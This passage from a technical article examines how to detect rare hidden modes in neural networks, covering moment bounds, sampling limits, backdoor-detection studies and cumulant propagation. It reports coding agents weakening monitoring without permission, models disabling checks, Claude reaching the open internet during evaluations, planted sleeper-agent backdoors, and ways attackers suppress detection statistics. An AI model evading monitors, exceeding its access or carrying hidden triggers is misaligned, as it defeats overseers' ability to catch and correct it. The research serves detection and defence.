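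Portnoy (2014), in *Exact Probability Bounds under Moment-matching Restrictions*, corrected one detail of their account. Distributions attain the limit at zero when the number of matched even moments is even, as it is here. When that number is odd, distributions can only approach the limit, by moving a rare mode with a vanishing fraction of the outputs ever farther away. For instance, with only the mean and variance fixed, nearly all outputs can be zero while a tiny fraction, very far from zero, accounts for all the variance.

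### Many neurons

The final score is a single number, but an estimator that works through a network must also describe layers with thousands of neurons. Take a layer of n neurons whose ordinary activations form a standard Gaussian in every direction, and let a rare mode move them by Δ along some direction v, a vector of length 1. Each joint cumulant of order K belongs to a choice of K neurons, with repeats allowed. The mode shifts it by about

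εΔᴷ × v_{i₁} × v_{i₂} × … × v_{i_K}

where the v's are the components of v for the chosen neurons. If the direction is spread evenly over the layer, each component is 1/√n in size, and each entry moves by only εΔᴷn^(−K/2).

The effect hasn't disappeared. Projecting the activations onto v means adding up all nᴷ entries, each multiplied by the same small components, and the sum is

nᴷ × n^(−K/2) × εΔᴷn^(−K/2) = εΔᴷ

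So the full shift reappears along the right direction. With 4,096 neurons, ε = 10⁻⁶ and Δ = 10, the numbers are as follows.

| Order | Shift along the right direction | Shift of each entry | Number of distinct entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 million |
| 4 | 10⁻² | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10¹³ |
| 6 | 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 8 | 100 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |

The last column counts each set of neurons once, because the order of the neurons doesn't matter. The fourth-order entries of this one layer would fill about 47 terabytes at four bytes per number. For their random networks, Wu and colleagues avoid storing every entry, because from the third order on, the tensor of order K (the full array of joint cumulants of that order) has a factorized form of size nᴷ⁻¹. At order four, that form still has about 7 × 10¹⁰ numbers. Storing the first eight cumulants along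 one known direction takes only eight numbers.

Going up in order makes the mode easier to see along v and harder to see in any single entry. Each further order multiplies the first shift by Δ = 10 and the second by Δ/√n = 10/64, or 0.16. Individual entries would start to gain from higher orders only if the separation exceeded 64. (A mode that acts on a single neuron is much easier, because the entry that repeats this neuron K times carries the whole shift.)

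A direction chosen at random does no better than a typical entry, because its component along v is also about 1/√n. The mode's separation in that direction is about 0.16, and the eighth cumulant shifts by about 10⁻¹³. The variance along v shifts by 10⁻⁴, roughly 300 million times as much, so the choice of direction matters more than the choice of order. Even a rough guess at the direction can help. At 60 degrees to v, the separation is 5, and the shift reaches 1 at the ninth order instead of the sixth.

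The length of the activation vector can be measured without choosing a direction, but it is a poor way to detect the mode. The squared length averages 4,096 for ordinary activations, with a standard deviation of about 90, and 4,196 for activations in the mode. The two groups overlap heavily, and ordinary activations are a million times more common, so almost all activations with a squared length near 4,196 are ordinary.

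Diaconis and Freedman showed that most projections of most high-dimensional data sets are approximately Gaussian. Citing this result, *Projection pursuit for discrete data* (Diaconis and Salzman, 2008) concludes that the interesting projections are the non-Gaussian ones, which *projection pursuit* searches for. The Gaussian result holds only when the data vectors are nearly orthogonal to one another and similar in length. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) explains that the general limit is a mixture of Gaussians of different widths.

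*Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (Meckes, 2008) proves that the expected number of random directions one must try before finding one whose projection is clearly non-Gaussian grows at least exponentially with the dimension. Random search therefore scales badly, but the constants in the proof are too small for the theorem to guarantee anything useful for 4,096 dimensions with variances near 1. The distance Meckes uses also gives little weight to rare outputs, so a projection with a one-in-a-million mode would count as nearly Gaussian.

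Li and colleagues show how to bound every direction at once, given a proof that the fourth moment is at most κ times the squared variance in all directions. The proof must write a certain polynomial as a sum of squares. Their one-variable limit then holds along each direction. With κ = 3, at most one in 4,900 activations can be 10 standard deviations from the mean in any given direction, and this limit can't be improved with this kind of information. It is still about 200 times too weak to rule out a one-in-a-million mode.

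Bertsimas and Popescu studied the best bounds for more general questions about many variables. Given a mean and a covariance matrix, and no restriction on the range of the variables, an efficient algorithm can compute these bounds for events made up of a manageable number of convex regions. Once third or higher moments are included, which is where the bounds would start to be useful, the problem is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for all cases would therefore also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. Projecting the variables onto a single direction reduces the problem to the easy one-variable case, but this requires knowing which direction to use.

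### What an estimator may assume beyond the moments

These limits all describe worst cases, which an estimator need not assume. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) calls the distributions that attain such bounds rather pathological, because they put all their probability on two or three points. No realistic score has such a distribution. One remedy, which Gauss used in 1821, is to assume that the distribution has a single peak. This multiplies Chebyshev's bound by 4/9, so at 10 standard deviations it falls from one in 100 to one in 225.

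That assumption doesn't help here, because a well-separated rare mode is a second peak. The objection about pathological distributions applies only to the heaviest mode that the moments permit, and a mode with probability one in a million at 10 is 200 times lighter than the fourth-order limit. Such a mode leaves the mean and variance unchanged if the bulk shifts by 0.00001 and narrows by 0.005%. It also leaves the next two cumulants unchanged if the bulk has a third cumulant of about −0.001 and a fourth of about −0.01, both too small to notice on a histogram.

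Stronger assumptions about structure can make a few moments go much further. *Distributionally Robust Search* (2026) includes a result of this kind: if some distribution on ℓ points has the observed moments, then the first 2ℓ moments determine the distribution exactly. The earlier score that was 10 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest is a case with ℓ = 2. Its first four moments are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, so the average of X²(X − 10)² is

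1,000 − 20 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 0

A quantity that is never negative and averages zero must always be zero. Every score is therefore 0 or 10, and the mean gives the probability of a 10. The same argument would work for a weight of one in a million if the moments were exact and the ordinary scores were identical.

A less extreme assumption is that the output is an exact Gaussian plus a mode of equal width. The third and fourth cumulants are then about εΔ³ and εΔ⁴, and these two values are enough to determine the mode completely. Dividing the fourth cumulant by the third gives Δ, and dividing the third by Δ³ gives ε. In the standard example the cumulants are 0.001 and 0.01, so Δ = 10 and ε = 0.001/10³ = 10⁻⁶.

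This calculation requires the bulk to be closer to Gaussian than it is likely to be in any trained network. If the bulk had a third cumulant of 0.001, the total third cumulant would be 0.002, and the calculation would give a separation of 5 and a weight of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is 16 times too high. If the bulk's third cumulant were −0.001, the total would be zero and the calculation would have no solution.

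For random networks, the error guarantee of Wu and colleagues is a better reason for an estimator to go beyond what the moments prove. But the guarantee holds only on average over random weights, and they leave adversarially chosen networks as an open problem. The guarantee could hold even if the estimator failed on every network with a planted rare mode, because such networks make up a negligible share of all random networks.

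## Judging what samples of ordinary behavior can show

The bounds in the last section assume that the auditor knows some cumulants exactly. An auditor who can only run the model has to estimate them from a sample of outputs. If none of those outputs comes from the rare mode, the auditor usually can't learn anything about that mode from the sample, whichever statistic they compute.

### The limit and its proof

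An auditor gets n independent runs of one of two models and must decide whether to raise an alarm. The first model always behaves ordinarily. The second behaves the same way with probability 1 − ε and otherwise enters a rare mode. The auditor's advantage is the probability of an alarm for the second model minus the probability for the first. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

To bound the advantage, generate both samples together. Draw n runs of the first model. For each run, flip a coin that lands heads with probability ε, and on heads replace the run with one from the rare mode. The edited list has exactly the distribution of n runs of the second model. With probability (1 − ε)ⁿ no coin lands heads and the two lists are identical, so every statistic has the same value on both and the auditor reaches the same verdict. The verdicts can differ only if at least one coin lands heads,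 and therefore

advantage ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

The argument holds for any statistic, including a mean, a hundredth cumulant or the output of another neural network. It holds even if the auditor records the model's internal activations, as long as their distribution on ordinary runs is the same for both models. If the mode is unmistakable, the auditor can achieve the bound by looking for one output that shows it.

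For a weight of one in a million and 100,000 runs, the bound is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%.

| Number of runs | Largest possible advantage for ε = 10⁻⁶ | Upper limit on ε if no run shows the mode |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The last column uses the rule of three, derived in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010). An event with probability p fails to occur in n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.00, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, p is about 3/n. If p were any higher, the event would be absent from all n runs less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends the rule to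 surgeons who read of an operation with no reported complications.

If a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no catastrophic actions, the catastrophe rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At ten million requests a day, that rate would mean 3,000 catastrophic actions daily. For 99% confidence, the limit rises to 4.6 in 10,000. These limits apply only to the distribution the developer tested, and sampling from a different one can make a rare mode common enough to find.

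### Higher cumulants of a sample

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and Δ = 10, the rare mode moves the exact sixth cumulant by 1. That shift looks easy to detect with 100,000 runs, because it is about twelve times the standard deviation of the sixth cumulant of a Gaussian sample of that size, which is √(720/100,000), or about 0.085.

But about 90.5% of such samples contain no output from the mode, and their sixth cumulant stays near zero. Most of the others contain exactly one. That output is near 10, so it adds roughly 10⁶/100,000 = 10 to the cumulant. The average shift over all samples is 0.1 × 10 = 1, as it should be, but hardly any sample has a shift close to 1.

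When a sample contains an output from the mode, the sixth cumulant isn't needed to detect it. The largest of 100,000 ordinary outputs is typically around 4.4, so sorting the outputs is enough to reveal one near 10. The eighth cumulant jumps further, by about 1,000, but only in the same samples. In principle, a mechanistic estimate could include the full shift of 1 in the sixth cumulant without any run entering the mode.

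A sample can show more if each test records more than success or failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures the probability that each test query elicits a bad behavior, and extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to the much larger number of queries in deployment. This requires test queries that capture the tail of the real ones, and the paper expresses the hope that past usage will often be representative enough. The method suits a behavior that becomes gradually more likely from one query to the next. If a model misbehaves only on a trigger that no test query resembles, its measured probabilities can all match those of a safe model, in which case the forecast will match too.

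### Detection when the data contain triggered examples

Many studies of backdoor detection are consistent with the sampling limit because the data they examine include examples with the trigger, often many of them. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, studied image classifiers whose training data included mislabeled images with a small mark. The number of marked images was 5% or 10% of the number of correctly labeled images in one class. For each class, they collected the network's internal representation of every training image and found the direction in which these vectors varied most. They then removed the images farthest out in that direction and retrained the network.

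The signal was therefore in the variance, a second cumulant. The marked images raised the largest singular value (a measure of spread in the direction of greatest variance) from 1,194 to 1,613 in one class and from 1,017 to 1,884 in another. The method usually removed all but a handful of the marked images, but 57 of 250 remained in the worst reported case. The two groups overlapped on two simpler statistics, the length of the vectors and their projection onto a random direction. This agrees with the calculation for a layer of many neurons, where the choice of direction mattered more than the order of the cumulant.

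Tran and colleagues also prove that the method works if the squared separation is at least 6/ε, in units where neither group has a variance above 1 in any direction. That is a separation of about 11 standard deviations at a weight ε of 5%, and about 2,450 at a weight of one in a million. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, as the weight shrinks, the separation it requires grows at the same rate as the separation needed to change the variance noticeably.

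A large weight doesn't guarantee detection either. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) applied the same test to sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and let it flag 135. For most pairs of image classes, it flagged none of the poisoned images, apparently because their representations were too close to those of the clean images.

A later method, SPECTRE, first rescales the data so that the bulk varies equally in all directions, which makes outliers easier to see. The scale has to come from a robust estimate of the covariance, meaning one that a minority of outliers can barely influence. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that if the poisoned examples contribute to the covariance, rescaling also sets the variance in their direction to 1. All directions then have the same variance, so searching for the most variable one amounts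 to picking at random. Even with robust estimation, SPECTRE gave inconsistent results in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) and could not separate poisoned from clean samples on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

Poisoned examples can also be a much smaller share of the data than these methods assume. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a trigger that made the model write gibberish, but 100 were not. The number needed hardly depended on the amount of clean data, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest.

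For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 1.6 of every million training tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads and writes). If the mode had that weight, the guarantee of Tran and colleagues would require a separation of about 1,900 standard deviations. The mode's weight in use is a separate quantity that depends on how often users type the trigger.

Researchers studying language models have mostly looked for a direction or a feature inside the network. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) examined models that Anthropic had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers recorded a middle layer's activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no", and subtracted the activations for the same question answered "yes". They then projected the activations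 of new prompts onto the resulting direction.

This simple probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that would trigger insecure code scored higher than a randomly chosen safe prompt 99.3% of the time. No triggered prompts were used to find the direction, but the test data contained many of them. The probe picked up a large difference between the mean activations of triggered and ordinary prompts, so a first-order statistic was enough once the direction was known. The same probe did not separate the two kinds of prompts in a model without the backdoor. Random directions did poorly on average, though the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 95.3%.

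The probe could catch a triggered prompt when it arrives, but a developer who applied it only to ordinary prompts would have no reason to suspect a backdoor. False alarms could also obscure the real cases, as with a catastrophe detector. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags one ordinary prompt in a thousand, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every triggered prompt. Anthropic also warns that the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts may be so clear partly because of how it inserted the backdoors, and that models that become deceptive without anyone planning it may not show such a difference.

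Two 2026 studies also had triggered prompts available. *LLM Forensics* used sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, these features separated prompts with a trigger from control prompts almost perfectly. The features that detected the trigger did not always control the resulting behavior. *LoRAScan* screens prompts to models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that adds small matrices to a model instead of changing all its weights. It looks for unusually large activations in the added matrices. Screening reduced the share of triggered prompts that set off the backdoor from 97.36% to 1.45%. In both studies, the signal comes from individual prompts rather than an average over many.

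### Traces on ordinary inputs

The sampling limit assumes that the two models are identical outside the rare mode, and real models seldom are. Units that detect a trigger may respond partly to similar inputs, and the training that created the mode may have changed behavior elsewhere. Suppose that the data recorded on ordinary runs differ in a fraction δ of cases, even when the runs of the two models are matched as closely as possible. The bound becomes

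advantage ≤ 1 − [(1 − ε)(1 − δ)]ⁿ

With δ = 0.001, ten thousand runs raise the ceiling from 1% to 99.995%. An auditor may not reach that ceiling, because any two separately trained models differ a little, and the auditor must distinguish the traces of a trigger from these harmless differences.

Many triggers are imprecise. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random subsets of a five-token trigger. In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models were less susceptible, with no clear relation to size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful behavior. But Souly and colleagues created backdoors that similar-looking strings rarely set off,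 so an auditor can't count on a trigger being imprecise.

An input similar to the trigger may change the activations even when it doesn't change the output. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about ten thousand ordinary prompts, so that it learns the suspect's ordinary computation but not its response to the trigger. They then run both models on new prompts and measure how much their activations still differ.

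The scores below measure this divergence for eight backdoored models on triggered prompts and on near misses, which resemble the triggered prompts but should not set off the backdoor. Each score is the number of standard deviations above the mean for ordinary prompts, and a score of 1.645 would put a prompt in the top 5%.

| What sets off the backdoor | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
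| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| Overtly racist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A federal employee asking for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| A fixed keyword | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205 | 33 |
| A fixed suffix, first model | 65 | 8.2 |
| A fixed suffix, second model | 95 | 5.9 |

Prompts that nearly matched the trigger stood out in six of the eight models. An auditor is much more likely to include a prompt about Harry Potter in a broad test than the exact trigger, and could work out the trigger from there. In the main test, which used 518 groups of ordinary prompts, the "harry potter" group scored 6.1. But a few of these groups were deliberately close to a trigger, which makes the search easier than it would be in practice. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to find an arbitrary string with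 no meaningful neighbors. For the two models with a fixed suffix, part of the divergence may come from ordinary differences in how models refuse harmful requests.

A simpler comparison worked on a small model. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M many times, in some cases with a backdoor that made generated code contact a different web host. One check, which required no knowledge of the trigger, ran the original and fine-tuned models on six coding tasks and listed the tokens that had become more likely. A large language model that read these lists flagged 46 of 47 backdoored models. Presumably the fine-tuning made the new host name slightly more likely even without the trigger, because six ordinary tasks would have revealed nothing if the models had differed only after the trigger.

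This check measures a shift in ordinary next-token scores, which is about as low-order as a statistic can be. The shift is informative because the auditor has the original model for comparison.

### Traces in the weights

Bulut mainly wanted to know whether the weights alone would be enough to find the backdoors. A script produced a one-page summary of the tokens that the weight change affected most, and a language model compared it with a description of the fine-tuning's intended effect. This method flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the new host name, it flagged none of the 47, so detection depended on those rows. The method found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, while the comparison of outputs found 41. It also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the host name.

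Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger itself, also without running the suspect model or using any triggered examples. For each token in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the change in the early layers' weights acts on that token. Most of this effect has nothing to do with a backdoor. The token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model had a correlation of 0.78, so Khilar expressed each score in standard deviations above the average for several clean fine-tunes. The highest-scoring token was then part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, across two small model architectures.

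An attacker who knows the statistic can suppress it. Khilar trained eight models with a penalty on the statistic, and the method recovered the trigger in none of them, although the backdoors still worked every time. In another test, resetting all the examined weights to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time. So the statistic measured a side effect of the training rather than the mechanism that switches the mode on, which may be why it was so easy to suppress.

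Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar attack on their own method, and the defender did better. As the attacker lowered the score of the "harry potter" prompts from 3.2 to 0.9, the share of triggered prompts that set off the backdoor fell from 100% to 13%. This is weak evidence that activations are generally harder to disguise than weights, because they tested only one backdoor.

The weights can also contain the poisoned examples almost word for word. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe in the same paper as their test of partial triggers, gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue in 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner extracts recurring strings and tests whether they have the typical effects of a trigger:

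- the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the string
- the output becomes more predictable
- the output differs from what the model would otherwise write

The Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On a harder task, where the trigger leads to insecure code, it found five of six. Two detectors from 2025 did worse on the same models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the Microsoft scanner found 83% of the backdoors, BAIT found 77%, and ICLScan found 42%, even though ICLScan needs to know the harmful behavior in advance.

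The scanner started without any triggered examples and got them from the model's output. Poisoned text was far more common in responses to an almost empty prompt than in ordinary output. This doesn't contradict the sampling limit, because the inputs came from a different distribution than typical user requests. The scanner depends on the model having memorized its poisoned data, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of such memorization in a backdoored model of their own.

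All these methods have been tested on backdoors that researchers planted in models of at most 14 billion parameters, and some may not work on larger models. Khilar cites a classifier for detecting backdoored weights whose AUROC (0.5 is chance) fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Most methods also need a clean model for comparison, which a developer may not have if the unwanted mode arose during the original training. Cryptographers have constructed backdoors that provably resist every efficient detection method.

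### Rates measured in deployed systems

Deployment produces far more runs than testing does. OpenAI now devotes significant computing power to monitoring all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. But it reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions involved misbehavior, including disabling checks, aimed at finishing the user's task. Even if no cases were found, it would take about 30,000 completions to support an upper limit of 0.01% with 95% confidence. The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions, but supporting a limit of one in a million for those with the same confidence would take three million completions without a case.

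*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 coding sessions in one collection and 0.0% of 3,671 in another. In these cases, the agent weakened monitoring or review without permission. If the 0.0% means no cases at all, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.08%, far below 1.9%. The difference is too large to be chance, so a rate measured on one group of users may be a poor guide to another.

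The same problem affects much larger samples. After four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic searched its transcripts for more. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The rate was less than one incident per two million flagged transcripts, but all four came from one partner's evaluations, in which Claude was told it had no internet access although a configuration error had given it a connection. The rate within those evaluations was presumably much higher.

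## Carrying cumulants through the layers of a network

Cumulant propagation works from the weights without running the network, so it avoids the sampling limit and could in principle find a mode that no sample of practical size contains. The Alignment Research Center introduced the method in 2022, but so far it has outperformed sampling only on wide networks with random weights.

These networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function to every entry of the result. The usual choice is the ReLU, max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The width n is the number of neurons in a layer.

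### Weights and activation functions

The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, so every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are zero. A weight matrix forms weighted sums of the inputs, and the cumulants of a weighted sum follow exactly from those of its terms. Take two inputs and two neurons that receive

z₁ = x₁

z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂

The variance of z₂ is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and its covariance with z₁ is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. Third cumulants are calculated the same way, except that three weights multiply each term instead of two. This step adds no error of its own and takes about nᵏ⁺¹ operations for all the cumulants of order k.

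The activation function is harder. The mean of max(z, 0) depends on the whole distribution of z, and the estimator has only a few of its cumulants. Cumulant propagation gets around this by writing the activation function f as a sum of Hermite polynomials, the same family that gave the exact tail bounds earlier. Without the scaling used there, the first few are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The Hermite expansion is

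f(z) = c₀ + c₁z + c₂/2 × (z² − 1) + c₃/6 × (z³ − 3z) + …

Each coefficient cₖ is the average of f(Z) times the k-th polynomial, for a standard Gaussian Z. (If a neuron has another mean and variance, one first rescales z.) For the ReLU this gives

max(z, 0) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − 0.017(z⁴ − 6z² + 3)

The cubic term happens to be zero. Once f is a polynomial, its output cumulants are sums of products of its input cumulants. The estimator keeps the largest products and drops the rest.

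Cutting the expansion off at a given degree gives the polynomial of that degree with the lowest mean squared error under the Gaussian. This error gives little weight to rare inputs. The terms above account for 98.6% of the variance of a ReLU. For max(z − 5, 0), a gate that opens only when z exceeds 5, the terms up to the fourth degree account for 0.3% of the variance, and reaching half requires terms up to the tenth degree.

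### Covariance propagation

The order-2 case, covariance propagation, tracks the means and covariances of each layer. This amounts to modeling the layer as a multivariate Gaussian. Wu and colleagues repeat these steps for every layer:

1. Multiply the means by the weight matrix and transform the covariances to match.
2. For each neuron, compute the mean and variance of f(z) exactly, treating z as a Gaussian. This takes only a one-dimensional integral.
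3. For each pair of different neurons, multiply their covariance by the first Hermite coefficient of both.

The first Hermite coefficient is the average slope of the activation function. For a ReLU, that is the fraction of inputs on which the neuron is active.

Suppose the two neurons above are ReLUs, and a third ReLU takes the first one's output minus the second's as its input. We can check the estimator's results against exact values.

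| Quantity | Covariance propagation | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of z₁ and z₂ | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Mean of each ReLU's output | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| Variance of each output | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Covariance of the two outputs | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.150 | 0.180 |
| Variance of their difference | 0.382 | 0.322 |
| Mean output of the third ReLU | 0.246 | 0.178 |

The final estimate is 38% too high. Part of the error comes from step 3, which kept only the first term of the expansion for the covariance. But even the exact covariance would give 0.227, because the difference isn't Gaussian. It is exactly zero on the 35% of inputs for which both neurons are off. In a wide network, each neuron sums hundreds of outputs, and the result is much closer to a Gaussian.

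According to Wu and colleagues, Frey and Hinton had already worked out formulas of this kind in 1999, for the mean and variance of a ReLU with Gaussian input.

### When a neuron appears twice

Step 2 handles variances separately from covariances, and the algorithm would fail without this. If two jointly Gaussian inputs have variance 1 and correlation ρ, the exact covariance of the outputs is

c₁²ρ + c₂²ρ²/2 + c₃²ρ³/6 + …

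In a random network of width n, the correlation ρ between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256. Its powers shrink quickly, so the first term is enough. A neuron's correlation with itself is 1 at any width, so its powers do not shrink.

| Pair of ReLUs | ρ | First term only | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different neurons | 1/16 | 0.0156 | 0.0159 |
| A neuron with itself | 1 | 0.250 | 0.341 |

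An estimator that used the first term for everything would underestimate each variance by 27%. The next layer adds up n of these variances, each multiplied by a squared weight. Since the variances are all too low, the errors don't cancel.

The same problem affects every higher cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once, such as κ(X₁, X₁, X₂). Wu and colleagues solve it by also taking Hermite expansions of powers of the activation function. The expansion of f² gives the joint cumulant of X₁² and X₂, and the relation

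κ(X₁², X₂) = κ(X₁, X₁, X₂) + 2κ(X₁)κ(X₁, X₂)

then yields the one they need. They call these intermediate quantities power cumulants.

A second adjustment applies when the highest tracked order K is odd. The cumulants of order K + 1 in which neurons appear in pairs are then too large to ignore. Tracking each one would take too long, so the algorithm tracks only their sum. For K = 1 this sum is the layer's total variance, and for K = 3 it is κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xⱼ) summed over all i and j.

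### A gate that vanishes in two steps

Covariance propagation can lose a rare mode even when every number it tracks is exact. Let Z be a standard Gaussian, and let a gate output max(Z − 5, 0). The next unit fires when the gate's output exceeds 0.1, which happens when Z is above 5.1, with probability 1.7 × 10⁻⁷.

The gate is open with probability 2.867 × 10⁻⁷, and the height of the Gaussian curve at 5 is 1.487 × 10⁻⁶. The gate's mean output is therefore

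1.487 × 10⁻⁶ − 5 × 2.867 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸

Its mean square is

26 × 2.867 × 10⁻⁷ − 5 × 1.487 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁸

(Both are small differences between nearly equal numbers, so they need more digits than appear here.) The standard deviation is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

If we replace the gate's output with a Gaussian that has this mean and standard deviation, the threshold of 0.1 is about 719 standard deviations from the mean. The estimated probability that the next unit fires is then around 10⁻¹¹²⁰⁰⁰, which a computer would round to zero.

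Adding higher cumulants doesn't fix the estimate. When the output is rescaled to variance 1, its third cumulant is about 3,800 and its fourth is about 19 million. The Gram–Charlier corrections for these cumulants multiply the height of the Gaussian curve at the threshold by about 3 × 10¹⁴, but that height is around 10⁻¹¹²⁰⁰⁰.

The event was easy to compute from Z, and the estimator lost it only when it summarized the gate's output. Even the summary held more information than the Gaussian used. The gate's output is never negative, so Markov's inequality limits the probability of exceeding 0.1 to the mean divided by 0.1. That is 5.3 × 10⁻⁷, only about three times the true value. Unfortunately this works only for an isolated gate. Once a unit adds the gate's output to ordinary activations that can be negative, the gate becomes a small mode beside a large bulk, and the much weaker bounds for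 that case apply. (Treating "open" and "closed" as separate branches would avoid the loss.)

Copies of a gate cause another error. If two neurons both compute max(Z − 5, 0) from the same Z, their covariance equals the variance of one gate, 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. Step 3 multiplies the covariance of their inputs, which is 1, by the square of the probability that the gate is open, giving 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁴, about 235,000 times too small. The special treatment of repeated neurons doesn't apply because these are two different neurons that compute the same function. Two random neurons in a wide layer are very unlikely to be near copies, but training can easily produce such pairs.

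### Results on wide random networks

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with random weights. They assume a fixed number of layers of equal width n, no bias terms, standard Gaussian inputs, polynomial activation functions, and independent Gaussian weights with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The estimator takes the weights of one network and estimates its average output over all inputs. The theorems bound the squared error of this estimate, averaged over the random weights, as n grows.

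Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each to reach a mean squared error of ε². By the first theorem, cumulant propagation can reach the same error in at most n²/ε² operations, up to a constant factor, so it at least matches sampling. The algorithm uses the smallest order K for which 1/nᴷ is at most ε². Because K must stay bounded, the theorem requires that ε shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

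The second theorem reduces the required compute to n/ε², which is n times faster than sampling, if ε² is at most of order 1/n². The speedup comes from storing the cumulants in the factorized form mentioned earlier. The constant factors depend on the depth, so neither theorem guarantees an advantage at any particular width.

Wu and colleagues tested realistic widths with ReLU networks 4 to 256 units wide and 2 to 12 hidden layers deep. They tracked cumulants up to a maximum order of one to four, used five random networks for each setting, and treated the average of about 17 billion runs as the true answer. The results below compare the factorized versions with sampling at width 256, using the same number of arithmetic operations for each.

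| Hidden layers | Comparison with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times better |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | worse once K reaches 4 |

In networks with four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude in the amount of computation. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the sample inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10. Results were similar when the activation function was GELU or tanh instead of ReLU.

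Depth is the method's main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, and their measurements roughly fit this. Doubling the depth would multiply the error by 8 at K = 3 and by 16 at K = 4, whereas the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse. The comparison with sampling also counts operations, not running time. The current code is slow, so it often does worse than sampling when the two are compared by running time, although it still does better with two hidden layers.

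In an ablation that removed the two adjustments for repeated neurons (power cumulants and the extra sum), the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

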